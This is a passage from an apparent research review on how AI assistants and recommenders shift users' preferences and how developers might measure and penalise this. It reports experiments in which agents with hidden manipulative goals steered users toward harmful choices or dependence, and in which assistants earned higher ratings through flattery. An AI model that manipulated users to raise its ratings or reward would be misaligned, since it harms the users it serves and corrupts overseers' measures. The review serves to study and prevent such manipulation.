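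People switched to a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another, in 61.4% of the shopping decisions made with the manipulative agent and 28.3% of those made with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which don't match its detailed results.) In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of techniques made almost no difference to how often people switched. The researchers suggest that the neutral agent may also have been biased, which could explain some of the harmful switches in its group. Others may have happened because people were torn between similar options and rated them differently the second time. A group that rated the options twice without talking to an AI would have shown how often that happens.

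The researchers wrote the fictional user's needs and budget, so they knew which option she should want. An assistant's developer rarely knows this about a real user. People may also be more careful with their own money than with a fictional user's.

The four experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory had no comparison group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues left it out because people in earlier control dialogues had hardly changed their beliefs. The 1.4-point fall in *Just the Facts* supports the assumption that beliefs change little without persuasion, although most of those participants were convinced believers rather than unsure. If the assumption is wrong, the division between 13.6 points up and 12.1 points down in the first experiment would change, but the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups would not, because anything that affected everybody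 equally would cancel out.

### What users think of the assistant afterwards

In the manipulation experiment, users' ratings were little help in identifying the harmful agents. Sabour and colleagues asked people to rate their agent for personalisation, soundness and informativeness, and found no significant differences between the three agents, though with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. In the shopping scenarios, 97.5% of people called the neutral agent helpful, compared with 86.8% for the manipulative agent and 78.9% for the manipulative agent that also had the list of techniques. About 13% and 29% of people in the two manipulated groups, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about it. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did.

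Users' ratings in the conspiracy experiments were mixed. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the AI that argued for the theory as stronger than those of the AI that argued against it (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84). They also found it more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because participants already half believed the theory, so one AI affirmed their judgement while the other challenged it. The second experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, gave similar results. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the AI had argued as instructed, the AI that argued against the theory got better ratings. Since users sometimes rate the more misleading assistant higher, a scoring system can't rely on their ratings to penalise it.

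What people wanted beforehand also affects their ratings. In the emotional-support experiments, people rated the AI conversation higher than the human one only if they had chosen an AI at the start. A language model judged the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. People who already preferred AI therefore gave higher ratings to much the same support, so an assistant that increased this preference might get better ratings without becoming more supportive.

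Researchers found a related problem in recommender systems long before people were chatting with language models. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how a system's predictions affect people's preferences for things such as television programmes. The experiments found *anchoring*, in which the number someone sees first pulls their own rating towards it. Ratings shifted in proportion to the distance between the prediction shown and the undistorted one. A recommender that learns from those ratings is learning partly from its own predictions. It is hard to tell from a rating alone whether the viewer enjoyed the programme more or just gave a number close to the one on the screen.

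### Beliefs and what people want to do

The conspiracy experiments measure beliefs, while the counterfactual baseline concerns what people want. Someone who stops believing that a vaccine contains a tracking device may start to want the vaccine, or may still not want it because she hates needles.

Most of the change in these beliefs appears to have come from evidence. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI argued normally, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told it to persuade without facts or reasoning. Telling it just to inform people lowered belief about as much as telling it to persuade them. The measured shift therefore comes partly from people learning relevant facts, and its size doesn't show whether the change was legitimate.

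The last of the four experiments by Costello and colleagues also measured what people intended to do. Before and after talking to the AI, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and estimated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 23.2 points out of 100, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. People may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that intentions change in fixed proportion to beliefs.

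In the emotional-support experiments, people's preferences may also have changed because their beliefs did. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Someone who chose an AI the second time may still have wanted to feel understood, as before, but become more confident that an AI could help with that.

### How long a shift lasts

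Most of these experiments took their second measurement within minutes of the conversation. The two 2026 papers on conspiracy beliefs don't report participants' beliefs weeks later, although a 2024 paper from the same group described the reductions in belief as durable. Researchers can't ethically leave people believing falsehoods to see how long the belief lasts, so in the experiments that raised belief, a second AI corrected the false claims before participants left. In the first of these experiments, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A developer who tried to undo a shift this way could also move users past their original beliefs.

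The 28-day trial gives a longer view. At the start and the end, its 981 participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a person. Over the month, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended on what people had been talking about:

| Topic of conversation | Chose an AI | Chose a person |
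|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Nonpersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial crossed these three topics with three ways of talking to ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the closest thing to a baseline is the nonpersonal group. Compared with that group, personal conversations raised the share choosing an AI by 12.8 points. The nonpersonal group's choices barely changed, so any effect that a month of daily chatting had on everyone was either small or cancelled out by something else.

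The groups' initial preferences differed, but the difference between personal and nonpersonal conversations remained when the researchers accounted for this. A bigger worry is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. The people who kept going may have been the ones who enjoyed taking part, so the results may not apply to those who would have given up.

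People were more likely to choose an AI at the end if their AI had validated their feelings more often, or if they had shared their problems more often. Sharing problems probably invites validation, and the researchers didn't assign either behaviour at random, so these associations don't show what caused the shift. The trial recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to when something went wrong. An earlier paper on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also examined loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, which a question about preferred partners can't measure.

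A field experiment on social media suggests why it matters when the comparison begins. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

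Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off and found little change in political attitudes. As Nature Asia points out, they couldn't show whether the algorithm had influenced people before the experiments began. The results from X suggest that this influence can remain after the algorithm is switched off.

For the same reason, if a developer took an assistant away from regular users for a month and found no change in what they wanted, she couldn't conclude that the assistant had never changed their wants. To measure its initial effect, she would have to randomly assign access among people who had never used an assistant, and their reasons for avoiding one might make them respond differently from everyone else.

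## Predicting the missing preferences with models of users

To score a single conversation, a developer has to predict that user's own baseline, because experiments give only averages. The most detailed method comes from research on recommender systems, whose logs record what each user saw and picked.

### From choices to preferences

In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues treat a user's preferences uₜ and each item of content x as vectors (lists of numbers), so that x·uₜ is the item's value to her. The recommender has access only to the selection it offered, sₜ, and the item she picked, xₜ, and not to uₜ itself.

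Getting from picks to preferences requires a rule for how people choose. The paper assumes this one:

P(xₜ = x | sₜ, uₜ) ∝ P(sₜ = x) · exp(β x·uₜ)

A user is more likely to pick a kind of item if it makes up more of the selection or if she values it more. β sets how consistently she picks what she values most. When β is zero, she picks at random from what she sees, and when it is high, she nearly always takes her favourite.

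The researchers then train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the records of past users. From everything a user has seen and picked so far, the network estimates how likely each possible u is to be her next set of preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of her next pick:

P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σ_u P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history)

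Training compares the network's prediction with the user's actual pick and adjusts the network. The training data doesn't have to include users' preferences or how they change, because the network can only predict picks well by learning both.

To predict how a new recommender π′ would affect a user, the developer runs a simulation. The network estimates the user's preferences, π′ offers a selection, and the program draws a simulated pick and adds it to her record. The program repeats this up to the step the developer is interested in. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each step.

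The choice rule is the weakest assumption, but the method can't do without it. Without the rule, a click on a football article could mean that the user likes football, or that she clicks carelessly on a page full of football. Carroll and colleagues considered learning the rule from the data as well, but the standard algorithm assumes that preferences change linearly and requires knowing in advance how many variables describe the user's state of mind. Even with a fixed rule, two different estimates of her preferences can predict the same choices. The researchers dealt with this by restricting the form of the network's estimates, which was enough in their experiments.

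### Forecasting and reconstruction

These simulations start from the user's current preferences, even if the recommender has already changed them. For a counterfactual baseline, the developer needs to know what the user would want now if her history had been different from the first step. For the woman who missed her brother's birthday dinner, a forecast made after eight exchanges starts from her resentment, while a reconstruction has to start from her wish to apologise.

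Carroll and colleagues use two more networks for this, described in an appendix. One works backwards and estimates the user's initial preferences, u₀, from her later picks. The other works forwards from that estimate under a different recommender:

P(u_T under π′ | record under π) ≈ Σ P(u_T under π′ | u₀) · P(u₀ | record under π)

where the sum runs over all possible values of u₀. The difficulty is training the forward network, since no record shows the same user living through two different histories. The researchers train it to reproduce each user's real history from her estimated starting point, and then replace the recommender. This relies on the network having learned how people react to content in general, including content that the old recommender rarely showed.

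The reconstruction also omits the user's beliefs and expectations, which affect her later preferences, because only her initial preferences pass from one network to the other. Two users with the same initial preferences would get the same reconstruction, even if one trusted everything she read and the other didn't.

### A test on simulated users

Nobody can check such estimates against real people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the network in their simulated world, where they knew each user's preferences. They divided its circle of preferences into 36 sections and started most users near 130°. Users chose most consistently around 80° and 270°, which made these two regions attractors. Users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

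The researchers generated 10,000 records of 10 steps each, trained the network on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an oracle, an exact calculation based on full knowledge of how preferences changed in this world. The network predicted users' next preferences and next picks almost as well as the oracle did. It also predicted well how 1,000 users would drift if they saw random recommendations. This last test was fairly easy, because the recommender had behaved almost randomly in half of the training records.

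They then gave the network a wrong choice rule, with incorrect values of β around the circle. It still did about as well as the oracle, although its results got worse as the rule became more wrong. The network also predicted users' picks less accurately with a wrong rule. A developer can observe picks, so she could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts them best.

Reconstruction was somewhat less accurate than forecasting. The effect of the errors is clearer in the scores, especially for the long-horizon recommender:

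| Score of the long-horizon recommender | True value | Estimate from the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at each moment | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| By their natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Shift term (first row minus second) | 8.58 | 3.53 |

The learned model detected a shift but underestimated it by more than half. It also gave some recommendations a positive natural-preference score when the score should have been negative. The estimates still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting users, so they may be good enough for choosing between systems, but they would have been much too lenient as a score for a particular system.

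### Predicting how a conversation changes someone

Two parts of this method have no obvious equivalent for an assistant. The first is a choice rule, which can describe how a recommender's user picks from a selection. An assistant's user can type anything, and no accepted rule links "thanks, that helps" to a set of preferences. The second is data from users who saw nearly random content, which a recommender's logs can include. For an assistant, the most important cases are people who didn't have a conversation, and its logs contain none of them.

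Language models can at least read a transcript and estimate how the conversation affected the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some groups, the assistant had a hidden goal, which could be beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Someone who asked about loneliness, for instance, rated whether AI can provide emotional support.

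Four language models then read each transcript, together with the first rating, and predicted the second:

| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual change | Average size of error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the transcripts contain information about who moved and in which direction. But ratings moved by an average of just under 16 points, up or down, so always predicting no change would have given the same average error. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than that. Adding the participants' demographics and personality scores made little difference for most of the models.

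Looking for manipulative language didn't work either. Shen and colleagues applied several existing tests for deception and manipulation to the same transcripts, and nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people moved. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, which had a weak correlation of 0.14. Someone can be unmoved by many manipulative tactics and still change their mind after a mild remark.

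The models' predictions were least accurate when the assistant had a beneficial hidden goal and personal information about the user, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that subtle influence is harder to predict. If so, a developer who used such a model to score conversations would have the most trouble measuring subtle influence, which users and reviewers are also least likely to notice.

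Other evidence suggests that models misjudge persuasion in similar ways. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight language models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their mind. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

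Some models, such as GLM-4.7, missed many real changes of mind, while others, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mostly reported changes that hadn't happened. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the people, so they share many mistakes that averaging their answers wouldn't remove. One is giving too little weight to emotional appeals. They might therefore underestimate the shift in the birthday case, where the assistant influences the woman mainly by sympathising with her.

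The forum's marks are a crude measure, since people may not mark a reply that changed their view only slightly. The comparison is still a reason for caution about using a language model in place of a user to judge whether the user changed.

### How realistic simulated users are

A developer who trains an assistant on simulated conversations needs the simulated users to react as people would. One way to check this is to test the resulting assistants with real people. When Suh and colleagues did so, only the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages beat its untrained version. The assistant trained with a role-playing model did no better than chance.

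This problem did not show up in conversations with the role-playing simulator, where the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 through training. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the learned simulator, because it had learned to do well with an unusually cooperative partner.

Suh and colleagues tried to make the role-players more realistic by giving them real users' opening messages and assigning them personality traits, such as impatience. On a set of tasks taken from real conversations, the best resulting assistant beat the untrained version 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the one trained against the learned simulator. Using a larger model as the role-player made no significant difference, while a larger learned simulator produced a better assistant. Larger models probably write more fluently without writing more like users. The study with real people covered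 only writing tasks, such as blog posts and personal statements, so the gap may differ for personal advice.

Small errors in a simulated user can also add up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with simulated users, J_sim, can differ from its total reward with real ones, J_real:

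|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · [H·δ₀ + (H − 1)·δ₁ + … + 1·δ_H−1]

Here H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ measures how much the simulated user's reaction at turn i differs from a real user's. An error on the first turn counts H times because it can distort every later turn. If the error is the same size δ on every turn, the bracketed sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. This is a worst case, and errors in practice may partly cancel.

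In their experiments, simulators that had only been told to act like users often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one. Training an assistant against such a simulator lowered its document-editing score, which measures overlap with the intended text, from 32.2 to 26.1. Training against a simulator that had learned from recorded dialogues instead raised the score to 34.6. However, a much larger language model had played the user in those dialogues, so the experiment shows the benefit of imitating that model and provides little evidence about real people.

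This kind of realism helps the assistant learn to handle vague requests and complaints, but the developer can't use it to learn what a user would have wanted without the conversation. The goals in Suh and colleagues' experiment were fixed, so even a perfect imitation of a real user's writing style would have left out preference shifts.

### Simulated users who already know the ending

The source of a simulated user's goal matters too. Suh and colleagues used a language model to summarise each user's goal from recorded conversations. This is convenient, but a summary of a whole conversation can include changes to the user's goal that the assistant caused. A summary of the woman's conversation might give her goal as getting support in a quarrel with her brother. A simulated user with that goal would start out resentful, even if the new assistant was about to write the apology she originally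 came for.

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call this problem *look-ahead bias* and illustrate it with an assistant that recommends one of two items in a shop. Customers buy the first item 20% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 80%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. The developer labels each conversation by how it ended and trains a simulator to act out the labels.

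She then tests a new assistant that always recommends the better item. Real customers would buy 80% of the time. But half of her simulated customers are labeled "buys" and half "leaves", and they follow their labels whatever the assistant recommends. The simulated success rate stays at 50%, so she can't see the improvement.

The same error would ruin a counterfactual baseline. If the developer describes a user by how she felt at the end and then simulates her without the assistant, the simulated user will still feel that way, so the estimated shift will be close to zero however much the assistant changed her. Farquhar and colleagues require that a baseline not depend on the assistant's actions, which rules this out.

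The reconstruction method for recommenders also uses later behaviour, but more safely. It uses the user's later picks only to estimate her initial preferences, taking into account what the recommender was showing her when she made each pick. It then simulates how a user with those initial preferences would react to the new recommendations. This works as long as the estimate doesn't include changes in her preferences that the old recommender caused.

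Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that labelled simulators become more erratic as conversations get longer. They trained simulators on conversations between people and several shopping assistants with different styles, then tested them on assistants with new styles. With a very terse assistant, real customers wrote about 12 words per turn, while the standard labelled simulator wrote 25 and expressed negative feelings more than twice as often. Across the new assistants, the variance in how much the simulated customers wrote was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns. It grew by a factor of about 1.42 with each turn.

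They propose three remedies. A developer can describe simulated users only by traits they had before the conversation, such as impatience. She can have the simulator update the user's mood and aims at every turn, using only what has happened so far. Or she can give the simulator a description of the new kind of assistant, so that its predictions aren't based on the old one. Combining the second and third kept the variance within about 7% of the human figure at every length.

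The first remedy is the most useful for the counterfactual baseline. The third does not help with a no-contact baseline, because a simulator trained on conversations has no data on users who did not have one.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

Most simulators only write the user's messages, so another model has to score the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to also produce the user's private reaction. After each assistant reply, the simulator writes a short thought, notes whether the assistant followed the instructions, and gives a rating from 1 to 5 before writing the next message.

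The training examples came from real chat logs. The users in those logs hadn't recorded their thoughts or ratings, so a large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated them. To check the simulators against real opinions, Naous and colleagues used 909 conversations that people had rated themselves. The simulators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ones, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes without this training.

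Using the ratings directly as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge. On a set of test tasks, assistants trained directly on the ratings met 41.4% of the requirements and those trained with a judge met 41.1%, up from 28.8% before training. Removing the judge also cut the computation by more than half.

However, the simulated user rates each reply after reading it, so the sum of the ratings is close to real-time reward. If the simulation is realistic enough that replies can change the simulated user's preferences, the assistant can get higher ratings by changing them. Making the simulation more realistic would then strengthen this incentive.

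A developer could bring such a simulator closer to the counterfactual baseline by showing the outcome of the conversation to a second copy that has seen only the user's opening request, and using that copy's rating. In the birthday case, this copy would rate the outcome as a user who still wanted an apology written and got none. Naous and colleagues didn't test this, and a correlation of about 0.4 with real ratings allows large errors.

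### Asking the user first

A much simpler way to find out what someone wants before a conversation is to ask them. The best evidence for asking comes from an experiment in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). In it, 391 people in the UK gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again on a five-point scale. Six language models then simulated each participant using that person's demographic details and personality scores.

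When the models also had the participant's real first answer, five of the six did not systematically predict the second answer too high or too low. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model. They also predicted many small changes, while real people usually kept their opinion and occasionally changed it a lot. Without the first answer, all six models failed because they couldn't infer a person's opinion from a profile, and starting from an invented opinion made their predictions of the final one unreliable too.

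A developer who tries to guess a new user's wants without asking has only a profile to go on. Asking the user one question before the conversation supplies what the models couldn't predict. It also meets Farquhar and colleagues' condition, provided that the interface asks the question before the assistant has written anything. If the assistant asked, it could learn to word the question to get an answer that is easy to satisfy.

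The answer is strictly a measure of initial preferences, but for a short conversation these are usually a good substitute for natural ones.

Users often say what they want in their opening message, before the assistant has had any chance to influence them. But these messages are often incomplete. The woman who wrote "Help me apologise to my brother" didn't say whether she mainly wanted to repair the relationship, stop feeling guilty, or avoid an awkward family lunch on Sunday. An assistant that talks her out of apologising might relieve her guilt but fail to repair the relationship.

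Asking for more detail may create the preference that the question is meant to measure. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people have fixed preferences to find, and they cite *How actions create—not just reveal—preferences*, by the psychologists Dan Ariely and Michael Norton. Answering a question is also an action. Suppose the interface has the woman rate, from 1 to 7, how much she wants to make up with her brother. Until then she may have felt only vaguely guilty. She types 6, partly because it seems the decent answer, and now she has told someone that she wants to make up with him.

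This could distort the measurement in either direction. She may feel bound by her answer and resist the assistant's flattery, so the conversation changes her less than it would have changed someone who hadn't been asked. Or she may have made up the 6 on the spot. If she says 4 afterwards, the developer will record a two-point shift in a preference that barely existed. The problem is worst for undecided users, such as the one who wondered about online bingo, and they are also the easiest for an assistant to steer.

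The question also determines which preferences count. If the interface asks the IT manager who smokes about his health goals, he will probably say he wants to quit. If it asks what kind of conversation he would like, he may say he wants reassurance. Both answers would be honest, but they would lead to different scores for the same reply.

Shen and colleagues asked participants unrelated questions at the beginning of their study to make the ratings less likely to influence what followed. A developer could also measure the effect of asking by putting the question to a random half of users beforehand and to everyone afterwards. If the two halves' final answers differ by more than chance would explain, the first question affected either what people wanted or how they responded to the conversation.

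Asking the user is less useful over longer periods, because an answer from last year has to be updated. A model could start from the user's real answer and simulate the year step by step. But Pohl and colleagues warn that each simulated step moves the population's opinions further from those of real people, and that the models need realistic starting opinions to be accurate at all. After enough steps, the simulation is again relying on invented opinions, despite having started from a real one.

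## Turning the baseline into a reward

A developer who has estimated what the user would have wanted without the conversation can score the outcome by that estimate alone, or combine it with the user's later rating, which at least comes from someone who has seen the result. A small change in how she weights the two can change which behaviour training favours.

### Two scores for one outcome

By the definition of the shift term,

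score after the conversation = score under the baseline + shift term

Training on post-conversation ratings rewards a point the assistant gains by changing the user as much as a point it gains by helping her.

Suppose the conversation about the missed birthday dinner can end in two ways. In outcome A, the woman leaves with a good apology, which she would rate 7 out of 10 with or without the conversation. In outcome B, she leaves with no apology, convinced that her brother should write first. She rates this outcome 9, but with the preferences she would have had without the conversation, she would rate it only 4. The shift term is 0 for A and 5 for B.

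The developer can add the two scores, with a weight v on the baseline:

total = after + v × baseline

A then earns 7 + 7v and B earns 9 + 4v, so B wins whenever v is below 2/3:

| Weight v | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 2/3 | 11.67 | 11.67 |
| 1 | 14 | 13 |

The threshold is B's advantage after the conversation (2 points) divided by its disadvantage under the baseline (3 points), so it differs from case to case. If better flattery raised B's score after the conversation to 10, v would have to be above 1. An outcome that users like much more afterwards but that is only slightly worse by the baseline can score higher overall at almost any weight. Scoring by the baseline alone is the only way to rule out every such trade.

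Errors in the estimated baseline also move the threshold. In the recommender experiments, the learned user model detected less than half of the true shift. Suppose the developer's model detects half of B's shift and puts its baseline score at 6.5 instead of 4. B then wins for any v below 4, and a weight of 1 would train the assistant to talk her out of the apology.

The developer could instead subtract a penalty, c times the shift term, from the score after the conversation. This comes to the same thing, because

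after − c × shift term = (1 − c) × after + c × baseline

A penalty of c = 0.4 matches v = 2/3, and c = 1 leaves only the baseline. A stronger penalty is not always safer. When c is above 1, the score after the conversation counts against the assistant, so the assistant earns more when the user is less happy with the result.

The developer has to score the outcome again using the baseline preferences, because subtracting how satisfied the user would have been without the conversation isn't enough. If the woman's satisfaction would have been 3 that evening, A improves on this by 4 points and B by 6, so B still wins.

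A system that rewards a model for changing people shows the same cancellation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade simulated people to accept proposals about matters such as healthcare and money. After each turn, a program copies the simulated person's side of the chat, asks the copy three yes-or-no questions and then discards it. One question is whether the person feels more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and the average of the three is the person's attitude, Bₜ. The persuader's reward for the turn is

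(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial attitudes. But the training method compares several conversations that begin with the same person, so the initial attitude is the same in each and cancels out. Rewarding the total change is then the same as rewarding the final attitude.

The trained persuader, which also received a reward for the final decision, got full acceptance in 52.5% of test scenarios. The best version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards got 35.8%. Asking a copy also helps a developer measure shifts in a simulated user, because the questions can't affect the conversation.

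*EIBench* (2026) describes a similar reward for emotional support. The assistant earns a reward for the overall result, and each reply also earns credit for making a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. An assistant trained this way could earn the same credit whether it calmed the woman by writing her apology or by persuading her that she owed none.

### A penalty for shifting users

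Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty in their 2022 paper on recommenders, using the simulated users described earlier. Their distance measure D is the sum of the shift term over all steps. They subtract it twice, once with users' initial preferences as the baseline and once with their natural ones:

E[ Σₜ xₜ·uₜ ] − c₁·D(initial) − c₂·D(natural)

Since each D is itself a difference between two scores, the objective reduces to a weighted sum of three scores for the same recommendations:

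E[ Σₜ (1 − c₁ − c₂)·xₜ·uₜ + c₁·xₜ·u₀ + c₂·xₜ·uₜⁿᵃᵗ ]

Here uₜ is the user's actual preferences at step t, u₀ is her initial preferences, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ is her natural ones. The researchers gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting c₁ and c₂ to one third. They describe this as hedging their bets about what a preference shift is worth. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts. The results fit the text.)

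They first trained recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences worked:

| Scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

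The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and raised its sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The shift term fell from 8.58 to 0.71 when measured against natural preferences, and from 7.57 to −0.93 when measured against initial preferences. The negative value means that users ended up slightly less pleased with their recommendations than they would have been with their initial preferences.

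Long-horizon training produced the worst sum without the penalty and the best sum with it. Planning ahead helps a recommender make users easy to please, but with a different objective it helps keep them near the baseline.

The sum is also what the penalised recommenders learned to maximise, so its rise to 16.05 shows that training worked but doesn't show that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues consider the sum a better proxy for true value than any of its parts, but they had no separate measure of users' welfare. Their plots show users' preferences staying closer to the two baselines, but the objective rewarded that too.

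The more informative results come from two more long-horizon recommenders, which the researchers trained entirely on the learned user model and then scored by the users' true preferences. The unpenalised one had a sum of 3.36 and engagement of 6.40, and the penalised one had a sum of 15.52 and engagement of 5.48. Training on the model's estimates lowered the penalised recommender's score by only about half a point.

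The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. It estimated the penalised recommender's sum at 15.15, close to the true value, but estimated the unpenalised recommender's at 7.17, more than twice the true value. Its largest error again favoured a recommender that shifts its users.

Another weakness of the training procedure is that it re-estimates the user's initial preferences at every step from her picks so far, which depend on what the recommender showed her. Because a learned estimator makes mistakes, the recommender could learn to show items that make her original preferences look easier to satisfy than they were. A perfect estimator would be unbiased on average, whatever the recommender did.

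### Training as if the user could not be changed

The penalty lowers a system's reward for shifting users. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the reward it gains by shifting them. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it, and users' preferences are one of their main examples. A system has an incentive to control users' preferences if its actions affect them and they in turn affect its reward. A *path-specific objective* removes the effect of the system's actions on preferences from the model used for training, but real users' preferences remain as easy to change as before.

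Training then works like this:

- The system observes the user's actual state.
- For each possible action, a simulation works out what would follow, using stand-in preferences for the user that don't depend on the action.
- Training favours the action with the best simulated return.
- The system takes an action in the real environment. The user changes or doesn't, and the next step begins from her new state.

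In ordinary training, the goal is to find the action a that maximises the return, given the preferences the user would develop after a. The path-specific objective instead uses the preferences she would have developed after some default action.

The paper's illustration is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short way, beside a river:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
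|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, task ends | 1 point, task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, task ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way for 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the person stays on the path in the simulation whatever the agent does. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short way.

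Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. It otherwise takes the open path, and averages 1.43 points. With an 11-point fine for barging that it wasn't trained on, it averages 0.9, while an agent that barges deliberately would score −1.

An assistant trained this way could still adapt to a user whose wants had changed. If the woman's husband persuaded her over dinner that her brother didn't mind, the assistant could help her with whatever she now wanted, but it would get no reward for being the one to change her mind.

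In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues group this work with natural shifts reward, because both rely on the preferences a person would have had anyway. They differ on the man who drinks less water than he would like. Natural shifts reward favours frightening him. In the path-specific simulation, he keeps his original aim and drinks the same amount whatever the system does, so frightening him earns no reward. Under the same rule, an assistant would get no credit for strengthening the IT manager's wish to stop smoking, although it could still get credit for practical help.

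Experiments on real users can't measure this objective directly over more than one step, because the user's replies would have to come from someone whose wants the assistant had left unchanged while influencing her in every other way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation. For an assistant, the result would depend on how well the simulated user imitates a real one.

In their test with the simulated news service, each recommender learned in the ordinary way. The researchers used the stand-in interests only in the periodic comparison to decide which recommenders to copy, which added less than 15% to the training time. They did not treat readers' loyalty as delicate, since they saw nothing wrong with winning it through good service, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

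Readers' interests still drifted, though more slowly, because an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Removing the incentive makes users safe only if they are *stable*, that is, if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A system could show it to him because it was interesting, even without an incentive to change his views.

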